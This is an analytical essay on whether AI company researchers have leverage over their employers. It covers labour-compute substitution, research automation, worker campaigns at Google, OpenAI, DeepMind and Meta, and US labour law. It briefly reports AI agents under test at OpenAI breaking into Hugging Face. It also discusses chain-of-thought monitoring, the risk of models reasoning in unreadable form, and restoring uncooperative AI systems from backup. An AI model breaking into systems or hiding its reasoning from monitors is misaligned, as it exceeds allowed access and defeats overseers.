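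The episode is much weaker evidence that employees could restrain a developer. If anything, OpenAI's employees removed a constraint, because the board they defeated had the authority to slow the company down and a legal duty to its charitable mission. Shear said, however, that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

If the same employees had demanded a six-month delay to the next model, Microsoft would have had little reason to offer them all jobs, and the delay would probably have reduced the value of their shares. Far fewer than 700 might have signed. They would have been just as hard to replace, but they would have lacked several other advantages that came from their actual demand.

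### Swapping researchers for computing power

A developer that loses researchers could try to compensate with computing power. For example, it might run more experiments and rely less on judgement about which ones are worthwhile.

Economists measure how easily a company can replace labour with computing using the elasticity of substitution, written σ. This is the percentage by which the company raises its ratio of computing to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning the company can replace one with the other fairly easily, and complements if σ is below 1. If σ is zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, so extra computing is useless without extra researchers.

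A common formula for research output F is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where K is research computing, L is labour and γ is the weight on computing. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a σ of 1 in its main model, then checked whether the data fitted a higher or lower value. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for frontier developers in particular. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024 as wages and computing prices changed.

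Whitfill and Wu got two estimates of σ, depending on how they measured computing. When they measured it by the amount of calculation, σ was 2.58, so researchers and computing were good substitutes. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest ones, and those keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by the number of such experiments it could support, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same spending decisions led to opposite conclusions because the price of raw computing had fallen steeply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages.

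To see what a stoppage would cost in each case, suppose labour has a weight of one-third. This follows an estimate, reported by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With computing held constant, research output would fall by these amounts:

| Share of researchers who stop | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ near 0 |
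|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% | 21% | 50% |
| 100% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose that a complete halt to research would cost the developer $100 million a week and that replacements take ten weeks to find. If half the researchers stopped work, the developer would lose about $180 million at the high value of σ and $500 million if σ were near zero. If they demanded the safety tests from the earlier example, which would cost $300 million, the developer would refuse at the high value but might agree near zero if it believed the researchers could hold out. At the high value, it could also restore its full output with about 30% more computing, perhaps by taking some from customers, but near zero no amount of extra computing would be enough.

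Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their headcounts included product and operations staff. They also had to guess how much companies spent on research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the true ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

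The measurements also cover gradual adjustment from year to year, whereas a strike can stop work overnight. That leaves a company less room to adjust, so σ is probably lower in a strike. The formula also assumes that all researchers are alike, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the ten who stopped work were the ten Turner had in mind.

The way researchers work gives some support to the lower value, because developers seem to need both researchers to come up with ideas and computing to test them. Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. But practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so developers have to test them on far more chips.

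A hiring freeze would slow AI progress much less than a walkout. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) forecasts how quickly AI systems will manage longer tasks, assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between computing and researchers. It estimates that halving the growth of computing would slow that progress by about 45%, compared with 50% if growth in staff made no difference. This implies that growth in staff accounts for only about a tenth of the progress. But with the same σ, research would stop entirely if all the researchers stopped working.

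If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power (σ) is low, a developer can't replace its researchers by running more experiments. It might still replace them with AI systems that design the experiments and interpret the results.

### Whether leverage is near its peak

Lovely argues that AI researchers should use their leverage soon, because they are working to eliminate it:

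1. Frontier developers can't train better models without their researchers.
2. In the absence of legislation, this makes researchers' labour one of the main influences on what the industry does.
3. Developers are trying to build AI systems that can do all AI research and development.
4. If they succeed, they can buy chips instead of employing those researchers.
5. Researchers will then lose their leverage, so they should use it while they have it.

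Lovely thinks staff might use this leverage to influence whether their employer signs a contract with the Pentagon, but probably couldn't use it to turn the company away from automating human work.

Developers can do without most researchers individually, but they may not be able to do without a few stars, or most of the staff acting together. Developers are also trying to automate research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each large US developer's effective workforce, counting AI systems, would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands.

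Researchers would lose their leverage after full automation, but it might rise before then, so it isn't necessarily near its peak now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, with the share that only people can do shrinking as AI improves. Suppose AI systems do 90% of the tasks in a project and people do the rest. If the project needs every task, the people doing the last 10% can still stop it, and there are fewer of them to organise, though everyone else would have lost their leverage by then. Brookings also expected employees' power to grow, but its reason was that the technology itself would become more powerful.

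Developers' own figures show that AI is doing much more of the work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In another Anthropic document, staff estimated their productivity gain at about four times. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. These numbers measure activity or opinion more than research results. OpenAI's starting share is also unstated, so the current share could still be small.

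*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to a researcher's judgement. It gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models the same kinds of research problem, with 40 hours on one H100 for each attempt. Both only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt on each task to reach comparable scores, although the margin of error was wide. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

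By this measure of efficiency, the best models' performance has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

Human direction still seems to matter, but the evidence is not clear-cut. Neither the human submissions nor the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component they considered invented, so the comparison doesn't show that people were more original.

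The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. One leading model rarely checked the variation. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, as often happens in real research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems, so they didn't test whether models can choose problems worth solving.

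Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI could keep speeding up its own development without more staff or computing power only if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% and think it is rising.

All this makes Lovely's conclusion plausible for engineers who mainly write code or run routine experiments, but less convincing for the people who choose which problems to work on, whose leverage may still be growing. Even partial automation could weaken a strike, though, because AI systems could keep some experiments running without the staff. According to OnLabor, US law is ambiguous on whether an employer may automate strikers' jobs during a strike.

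If AI systems did most of the research, they might in principle have leverage of their own, but the blog Bayesian Investor points out that a developer could restore uncooperative systems from a backup.

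## What AI company employees have tried

Employees of AI companies have signed letters, leaked documents, held sit-ins, sued, resigned and voted to unionise. They have rarely withheld their work collectively. OpenAI's staff came closest in November 2023, when they threatened to leave.

Most of the best-known campaigns have opposed military contracts. Since the summer of 2026, more have been about the speed and safety of AI development.

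### How often tech workers act

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' ResistanceGuide* (Abdalla, 2025) counts actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in an archive of national newspapers and more than 80 regional and local news sources in the US. A search in March 2025 for articles about the two companies' employees returned 11,859 results. Two people picked out 1,201 by title, read those in full and kept 154, which described 153 actions. Abdalla counted anything a person or group did on purpose to advance a political or social goal, so one engineer's resignation counts the same as a walkout by thousands.

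Anonymous leaks to the press accounted for 33 of the actions, quiet internal protests such as petitions for another 33, and lawsuits for 25. Workers acted most often over their own pay, benefits and employment status (43 actions). Pro-Palestinian and anti-war causes together accounted for 22, and AI safety was not among the leading causes.

Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and have since declined. Abdalla suggests that companies may have deterred workers by cracking down on protests, but newspapers may also have chosen to cover fewer of them, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

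The count leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic and ends before the disputes of 2026. It records what workers did and why, but not whether it worked, so Abdalla's claim that successes have become rarer rests on examples. The successes Abdalla cites are the campaigns against Project Maven and Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google cancelled.

### Military contracts at Google

In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 80,000 employees at the end of 2017, so the signatories were a little under 4% of its staff. A few others resigned. Google let the contract lapse in 2019 and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

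Google probably would not have left the project without the protest. It had taken on the work willingly and had no other obvious reason to leave.

The project continued. Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to governments, took over the work, according to Lovely, and Maven later became the system through which the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI in classified settings. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* adds that the US has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war. The employees changed what Google did but at most delayed the Pentagon. Google also dropped its pledge on weapons in early 2025, less than seven years after making it.

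The next big dispute went much worse for employees. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to press it to end the contract.

Google fired about 28 people that week and more in the days that followed. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* attributes the commonly cited total of about 50 to No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the protests. Google confirmed further dismissals but not that total. Fifty people would be about 0.03% of Alphabet's workforce. The number fired is only a rough guide to how many took part, since some of the fired workers said many of those dismissed had never entered the offices.

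Google said that everyone it fired had disrupted work inside its buildings and that the protesters had made colleagues feel unsafe. The workers filed a complaint with the US labour board, alleging retaliation. By late October 2026, nobody had reported an outcome.

Google kept the Nimbus contract. It could leave Maven by letting that contract expire, but Nimbus was probably much harder to leave. Abdalla reports that companies have begun to sign contracts with clauses that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from workers. An investigation cited by HR NEWS found that Google and Amazon are not allowed to restrict how Israel uses their products. If so, Google would have had to break a contract with a government to give the protesters what they wanted.

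The firings did draw attention to Nimbus inside the company. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, says she first learned of the contract because of them. She later helped organise her colleagues.

### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In early 2026, while the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, employees of two competitors, Google and OpenAI, published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They opposed the use of their companies' models for mass surveillance of Americans and for killing people without human oversight. Nearly 1,000 people at Google signed, about 0.5% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees. More than 100 signed at OpenAI, at most a few percent of its several thousand employees.

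That spring, more than 600 Google employees, about 0.3% of the workforce, signed a second letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse to provide AI for any classified work.

Neither letter prevented the contracts. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use". OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, SpaceX, Nvidia and the AI company Reflection made similar deals. The companies assured their staff that there would be safeguards, perhaps partly because of the letters. But Lovely considers the safeguards easy to get around, and the companies might have offered them anyway to calm the public.

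These percentages may understate how much the signatories mattered, because most of Alphabet's employees don't work on AI models. A letter from 600 Gemini employees would be a more serious threat than one from 600 employees across the company. But neither group of signatories threatened to withhold anything, so the companies had little to fear beyond bad publicity and perhaps some resignations.

### The union vote at Google DeepMind

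In May 2026, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind in London voted on whether to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with a union representing staff. According to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), 98% voted in favour. The union would be the first recognised at a frontier AI developer.

The National doesn't say how many people voted. The proposed bargaining unit, the staff the union would represent, had at least 1,000 people, but only those who had already joined the CWU voted. The vote therefore shows that union members were nearly unanimous, but it is much weaker evidence of what other staff thought. Liguori told an interviewer that DeepMind's staff broadly opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but disagreed about other military work, with many accepting the argument that Western countries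 need to defend themselves against Russia and China.

The union's supporters wanted Google to:

- stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI
- restore its old commitment not to make AI for weapons or surveillance
- set up an independent body to oversee ethics
- let individual employees refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

If Google refused, they would consider protests and a research strike, in which staff stay at work but withhold anything likely to improve the main models significantly. A DeepMind developer told The National that this could mean stopping all work on improving Gemini. Lovely reports that the organisers hoped to avoid detection by continuing to make minor updates.

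Withholding ideas is a clever form of strike because research is uncertain, and managers can't easily tell a withheld idea from one nobody had. But Google can't respond to a strike it doesn't know about, so staff would probably have to announce the strike and hide only who was taking part. Google would then have to guess how much progress it was losing. There is no public sign that staff have tried this.

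Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered instead to meet them through Acas, a British public body that mediates workplace disputes. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that bargaining under union recognition would cover pay, hours and holiday, and that business strategy was understood to be out of scope. DeepMind's staff could therefore win recognition and still have no right to negotiate over military contracts.

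DeepMind told staff by email that the talks could lead to a formal vote within months, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, accused management of leaving the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a formality. On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

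On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) described the ballot as coming soon. Steinhorn puts the number of staff the union would represent at 1,200, somewhat above the unions' earlier figure. The organisers hope that more than half of them will vote.

So far the campaign has brought Google into formal talks that it was unlikely to enter otherwise, but it hasn't changed any military contract. Another union, Prospect, may now speak to Google's employees across the UK about joining, according to *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026). The agreement lets Prospect recruit members but doesn't give it the right to bargain for them.

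### Asking for a slower pace

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a demand for slower development. The request, as worded in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*, was more modest. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, so a person could sign without believing that anyone should slow down yet.

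The 1,100 signatories may have made up a much larger share of the relevant workforce than those who signed the Pentagon letters did. Scher put the technical staff of frontier companies in the thousands, so the signatories could be a substantial fraction of that staff if most were researchers or engineers at those companies. But some worked for companies further from the frontier, such as Mistral, and some were executives.

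The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, according to Business Today. This makes it an odd example of employees constraining employers. Some of the people who would have had to respond to the letter had signed it, and the signatories made no requests of their companies and no threats.

Employees became more direct in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Staff at several companies asked top executives to pause development until the companies had better safeguards. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Days later, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google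 DeepMind, supported it.

It is hard to say how much of this the employees caused. Amodei had argued for regulation the year before, so the letter probably didn't change his mind. The Hugging Face attack and the reaction to Coxon's resignation would have put pressure on executives even without the letter. Altman's promise also depended on what his competitors did, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

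The companies later gave outsiders more access. In the autumn Anthropic agreed to let staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, use its offices and internal tools much as employees do. Employees may have helped make the companies more willing to do this, but outside access was not the central request of "Pacing the Frontier".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. According to a letter the three later wrote, Wang coined the term "pacing".

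All three had been trying to influence OpenAI from inside. Today's leading models usually reason in writing before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Over the summer, Balesni worried that developers would switch to designs that do more of their reasoning in a form researchers can't read. He and some colleagues wrote a proposal for AI companies to agree not to make that switch, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argued internally that METR needed more access.

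On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak, and Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. Investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on the METR investigation, had passed on the information, and they asked to see the three employees' messages with him. They found that some of the three had used the messaging app Signal and set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired all three about a week later.

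OpenAI says it fired the three employees because they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. In a public statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders said their investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond anything the three had described. They also said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

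The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post by Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR. He wrote that OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and had put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

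Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, never removed it when she asked, and then cited that access as the reason for firing her. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons for firing any of the three.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing OpenAI's evidence. A company can reasonably object when staff discuss sensitive work with an outsider in disappearing messages. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of its critics, and firing people without a written explanation invites that suspicion. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* says that the accusations of leaking now seem to be false, but doesn't explain why.

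On 8 October, the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it agreed. That month, it announced that it had run a pilot that embedded researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

The letter probably didn't cause this. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* notes that Altman had promised on 12 September, before the dismissals, to expand outside evaluators' access. The letter and the publicity may still have made it harder for OpenAI to break his promise. But Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. He is not neutral, but some of them have probably become more careful.

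### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Employees have also begun to organise across companies. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff on 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned. Its stated aims are to secure stronger safeguards and to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin suggested that people thinking of leaving should also ask how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

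By November the Coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author supports the effort. He doesn't expect staff to form officially recognised unions, but imagines looser groups that could, for example, demand that a company give independent evaluators full access by a certain date or reveal how it divides its computing power between projects. Such a group could also make a company's promises more credible, because employees would be ready to complain if the company broke them.

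Neither Astral Codex Ten nor The Irish Times gives the Coalition's size or reports any concessions it has won, and the Coalition is too new to call a success or a failure.

### Why some campaigns worked

One possible pattern is that employees win when they ask for something narrow that costs the company little, managers already disagree with one another, and no rival is ready to take the work. The table compares the main cases and Google's 2018 walkout over sexual harassment against these conditions. The entries for cost and management are rough judgements.

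| Campaign | Demand | Cost of agreeing | Support among managers | Rival ready to take the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Leave one contract | Small | Unclear | Yes | Google left; the project continued |
| Google walkout, 2018 | Several changes, including an end to forced arbitration | Small | Unclear | Not applicable | Partly won |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Reinstate two executives; replace the board | Small for investors | Strong | Not applicable | Won |
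| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Leave one contract | Large | None visible | Yes | Lost; Google fired protesters |
| Pentagon letters, 2026 | Limit military use; then refuse classified work | Probably large | Some sympathy | Yes | Contracts went ahead |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | Several changes to military and ethics policy | Probably large | None visible | Yes | Undecided |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Government support for tools to control the pace | Small | Strong | Not applicable | Executives agreed; effect unclear |
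| OpenAI safety staff, 2026 | Readable reasoning; outside evaluators | Unclear | Some | Yes | OpenAI agreed in principle but fired three |

What a company stands to lose by agreeing to employees' demands seems to affect their success more than how narrow the demands are. The Nimbus protesters, like the Maven protesters before them, wanted Google to leave a single contract, but they failed. "We Will Not Be Divided" objected to only two uses of AI, making it narrower than the later Google letter, and it also failed. By then, companies had seen the government punish Anthropic for insisting on similar limits, which made agreeing with employees look risky.

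Support from managers also seems to help a great deal, but it makes the employees' own contribution harder to judge, because executives who already want something may do it whether or not anyone signs a letter. A manager's sympathy isn't enough by itself. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, publicly criticised mass surveillance during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but Lovely points out that he stayed silent about Google's own contract.

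In these cases, whether a rival company was ready to take over the work doesn't distinguish the successful employee campaigns from the failed ones. Google left Project Maven even though Palantir was ready to take it over. But because Palantir was ready, the employees' victory had little effect on the project they opposed.

These few cases can't prove the pattern. They are famous disputes, so they leave out concessions that companies made quietly before anyone went to the press, as well as petitions that had no effect. It is also easy to conclude, after a company has agreed to a demand, that agreeing required little sacrifice.

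Other explanations fit about as well. Nearly 4% of Alphabet's staff signed the Maven letter, compared with about 0.5% for "We Will Not Be Divided", so employees may have lost in 2026 because fewer of them took part. Engineers also had a better job market in 2018, and Google has since become more eager to do military work. A fairer test would take a broad list of actions, such as Abdalla's 153, and record for each one what workers demanded, what their employer would have given up by agreeing, and whether they got it.

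Wiblin is more optimistic in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He argues that pressure on AI companies has achieved a lot for the modest effort put into it, partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and partly because the companies fear losing talent. The first reason fits the cases where managers were sympathetic. The second is harder to reconcile with Google's behaviour since 2024, unless Google had decided that few of the people it needed would leave.

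Activists think more disruptive tactics would work better. Abdalla surveyed current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in protests. They compared 37 tactics, four at a time, and picked the most and least effective and the most and least risky of each four. Strikes and disruptive protests at work ranked as both the most effective kinds of protest and the riskiest. Across all the tactics, the correlation between risk and effectiveness was 0.58, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

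Only five people completed the full set of comparisons, and they gave their opinions, mostly about tactics tech workers have rarely tried. But Liguori agrees with them. After she resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, she said petitions had not been enough and the staff should have gone on strike that year.

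## How these disputes differ from industrial ones

If DeepMind's researchers had gone on strike in 2026, as Liguori wished they had, Google would have kept running Gemini and charging for it. A car factory stops making cars soon after its assembly workers walk out, but a trained AI model is a large file of numbers that computers can run for customers while the people who trained it are on strike.

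A stoppage by AI researchers over safety would differ from a typical factory strike in several other ways too:

| | Factory strike over pay | Stoppage by AI researchers over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Better pay or conditions for the strikers | Less risk of harm to other people |
| When the company loses money | Within days or weeks, once stocks run out | Mostly months later, when the next model is late |
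| Replacing the workers | Often possible, if the law allows it | Easy for most individuals, hard for a whole team |
| The workers' own stake | Lost wages now, higher wages if they win | Shares that may fall if they win; for some, a visa |
| Who benefits | Mostly the strikers | Mostly people outside the company |

### Losses that arrive late

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in 20 weeks, but its researchers stop work for the first ten and the release slips to week 30. If the developer loses 10% of its revenue during the delay because customers leave for better models, then at OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $770 million a week, it would lose about $770 million in total. The losses would not begin until week 20, ten weeks after the researchers had gone back to work.

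That makes the threat weaker than the total suggests. During the strike, managers would have to make concessions to avoid a loss they could only forecast, and they would have ten weeks afterwards to make up some of the lost time.

Engineers who keep the models running for customers could hurt the company much sooner than star researchers could, even though many of these engineers may be easier to replace.

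Late losses to the company have some advantages for the strikers. In a research strike they stay at work and keep their pay, at least until management finds out, so they can hold out for a long time. If they want AI development to slow down, the stoppage itself partly achieves that, at least at their own company, whereas car workers striking for a raise gain nothing from the lost production itself.

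### What strikers stand to lose

Owning shares gives AI staff a financial reason to want their own campaign to fail. If a researcher holds $5 million in company shares and a successful strike for a slower release schedule lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $250,000. But a researcher who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can go without pay for much longer than a car worker can, so wealth may make AI staff less willing to strike but better able to keep going once they start.

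Foreign researchers in the US often depend on a visa tied to their job, such as an H-1B. Joining a strike doesn't by itself end their right to stay, but if the company fires them, they usually have up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave the country. A famous researcher could probably find a new sponsor within a week, but a junior engineer might not find one at all in a year of mass layoffs.

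In every strike, some workers are tempted to let their colleagues take the risks. The temptation should be greater when most of the benefit goes to strangers, because each striker receives only a tiny part of it. But people who act out of conscience may not weigh their own gain this way, and AI staff have signed many letters from which they had nothing to gain.

### Security guards and Meta employees

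AI companies also have disputes that look much more like industrial ones. Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher interviewed in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), says that from about 2014 to 2019 tech workers organised mostly around outside issues such as government contracts and immigration policy. After employers ignored them or retaliated, many turned to their own working conditions.

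In September 2026, the security guards at AI companies' offices went on strike over pay and benefits. They work for contractors such as Allied Universal and Securitas, not for the AI companies. Their union represents roughly 14,000 guards, at hospitals and other sites as well as tech offices, but The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) gives that total as the number who authorised the strike. *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* (Jones, 2026) describes the authorisation as a gathering of about 80 guards and union representatives in San Francisco.

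Contractors can replace guards easily. World Journal's *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商* cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that guards in California had a median wage of $20.09 an hour and a turnover rate of 91.6% in 2024. At that rate, contractors already hire nearly enough people each year to replace their whole workforce. They had offered raises totalling 65 cents an hour over two years, while the guards wanted a path to $30 an hour.

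In late August, before any vote to strike, Allied Universal warned of a possible strike, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days. TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* judged that this would have removed almost all the disruption, since staff had to be in the office only about a quarter of the time. KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reports that thousands of guards walked out on 18 September. By then, AI companies already knew they could manage without their offices for a while.

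Guards at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach had far more leverage that November. Only about 250 people, around 2% of their union's workforce at the ports, were guards, but the union expected thousands of dockworkers and clerks to refuse to cross their picket line. The terminals where the guards work handle roughly 85% of Long Beach's cargo. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026) reports that employers reached a tentative agreement on the day the contract was due to expire. Guards at AI companies do similar work, but AI researchers don't belong to their union and can avoid a picket line by working from home.

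Meta's employees also fought over their own working conditions, and their dispute affected AI development more directly. In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, software that recorded US employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some of what was on their screens to train AI systems to use computers. Employees couldn't opt out. According to Mint's *What is mouse-tracking software that has fumed Meta employees in US*, Meta was about to lay off around 8,000 people, and several workers believed they were helping to train their replacements.

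In May, Meta employees left flyers in meeting rooms and on toilet paper dispensers, asking colleagues to sign a petition against the software. More than 1,800 eventually signed, a little over 2% of the workforce before the layoffs. In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exemption, though Hale thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request (*We have heard your concerns*, 2026).

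Later that month, Meta suspended the whole programme after one of its engineers found that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta has not permanently cancelled the programme but has indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed.

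The petition probably led to the 30-minute pauses, but the leak seems to have done more to stop the programme. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the company would have fixed the leak and carried on if its staff had been content. Either way, Meta lost a source of training data. Its employees were supplying data as well as labour, and some had already withheld data by delaying installation of the software.

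### What US law protects

Meta's protesters cited the National Labor Relations Act in their flyers and petition, according to The Indian Express' *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*. The 1935 Act protects concerted activity, meaning action by two or more employees for their mutual aid or protection. A petition against monitoring at work is a clear example, and employees don't need a union to organise one.

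In the leading case on this, seven machinists with no union walked out of a freezing workshop at the Washington Aluminum Company in 1959. OnLabor recounts that they hoped going home would get the plant heated, and that the company's president fired them. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that the National Labor Relations Act protected the walkout. The machinists didn't have to make a specific demand first, and the company couldn't justify firing them with its rule against leaving work without permission.

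By the same reasoning, AI engineers could walk out together over dangerous overwork. It is much less clear that the Act would protect a walkout meant to protect the public from a dangerous model. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers at a paper company who wanted to hand out a newsletter about the minimum wage and a state law on union membership. The Court held that employees may try to improve their position as employees through politics and other channels outside the workplace. But it added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to be protected, and it didn't decide whether the Act would protect a strike for the same purposes as the newsletter.

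Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that safety campaigners should choose issues that also affect working conditions. His examples include the staffing of safety teams, protection for whistleblowers, and plans to automate AI research, which would eliminate the researchers' own jobs. He concedes that staff probably couldn't present the end of the world as a workplace issue, because such an issue has to affect working conditions more than it affects everything else. Opposition to military contracts is also hard to present this way.

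Workers can lose their jobs even when their strike is protected. In *Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court accepted that an employer may hire permanent replacements during a strike. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, explains that strikers with ordinary economic demands remain employees and can ask to return when a suitable job opens up. OnLabor points out that, for the worker, being permanently replaced is often no different from being fired.

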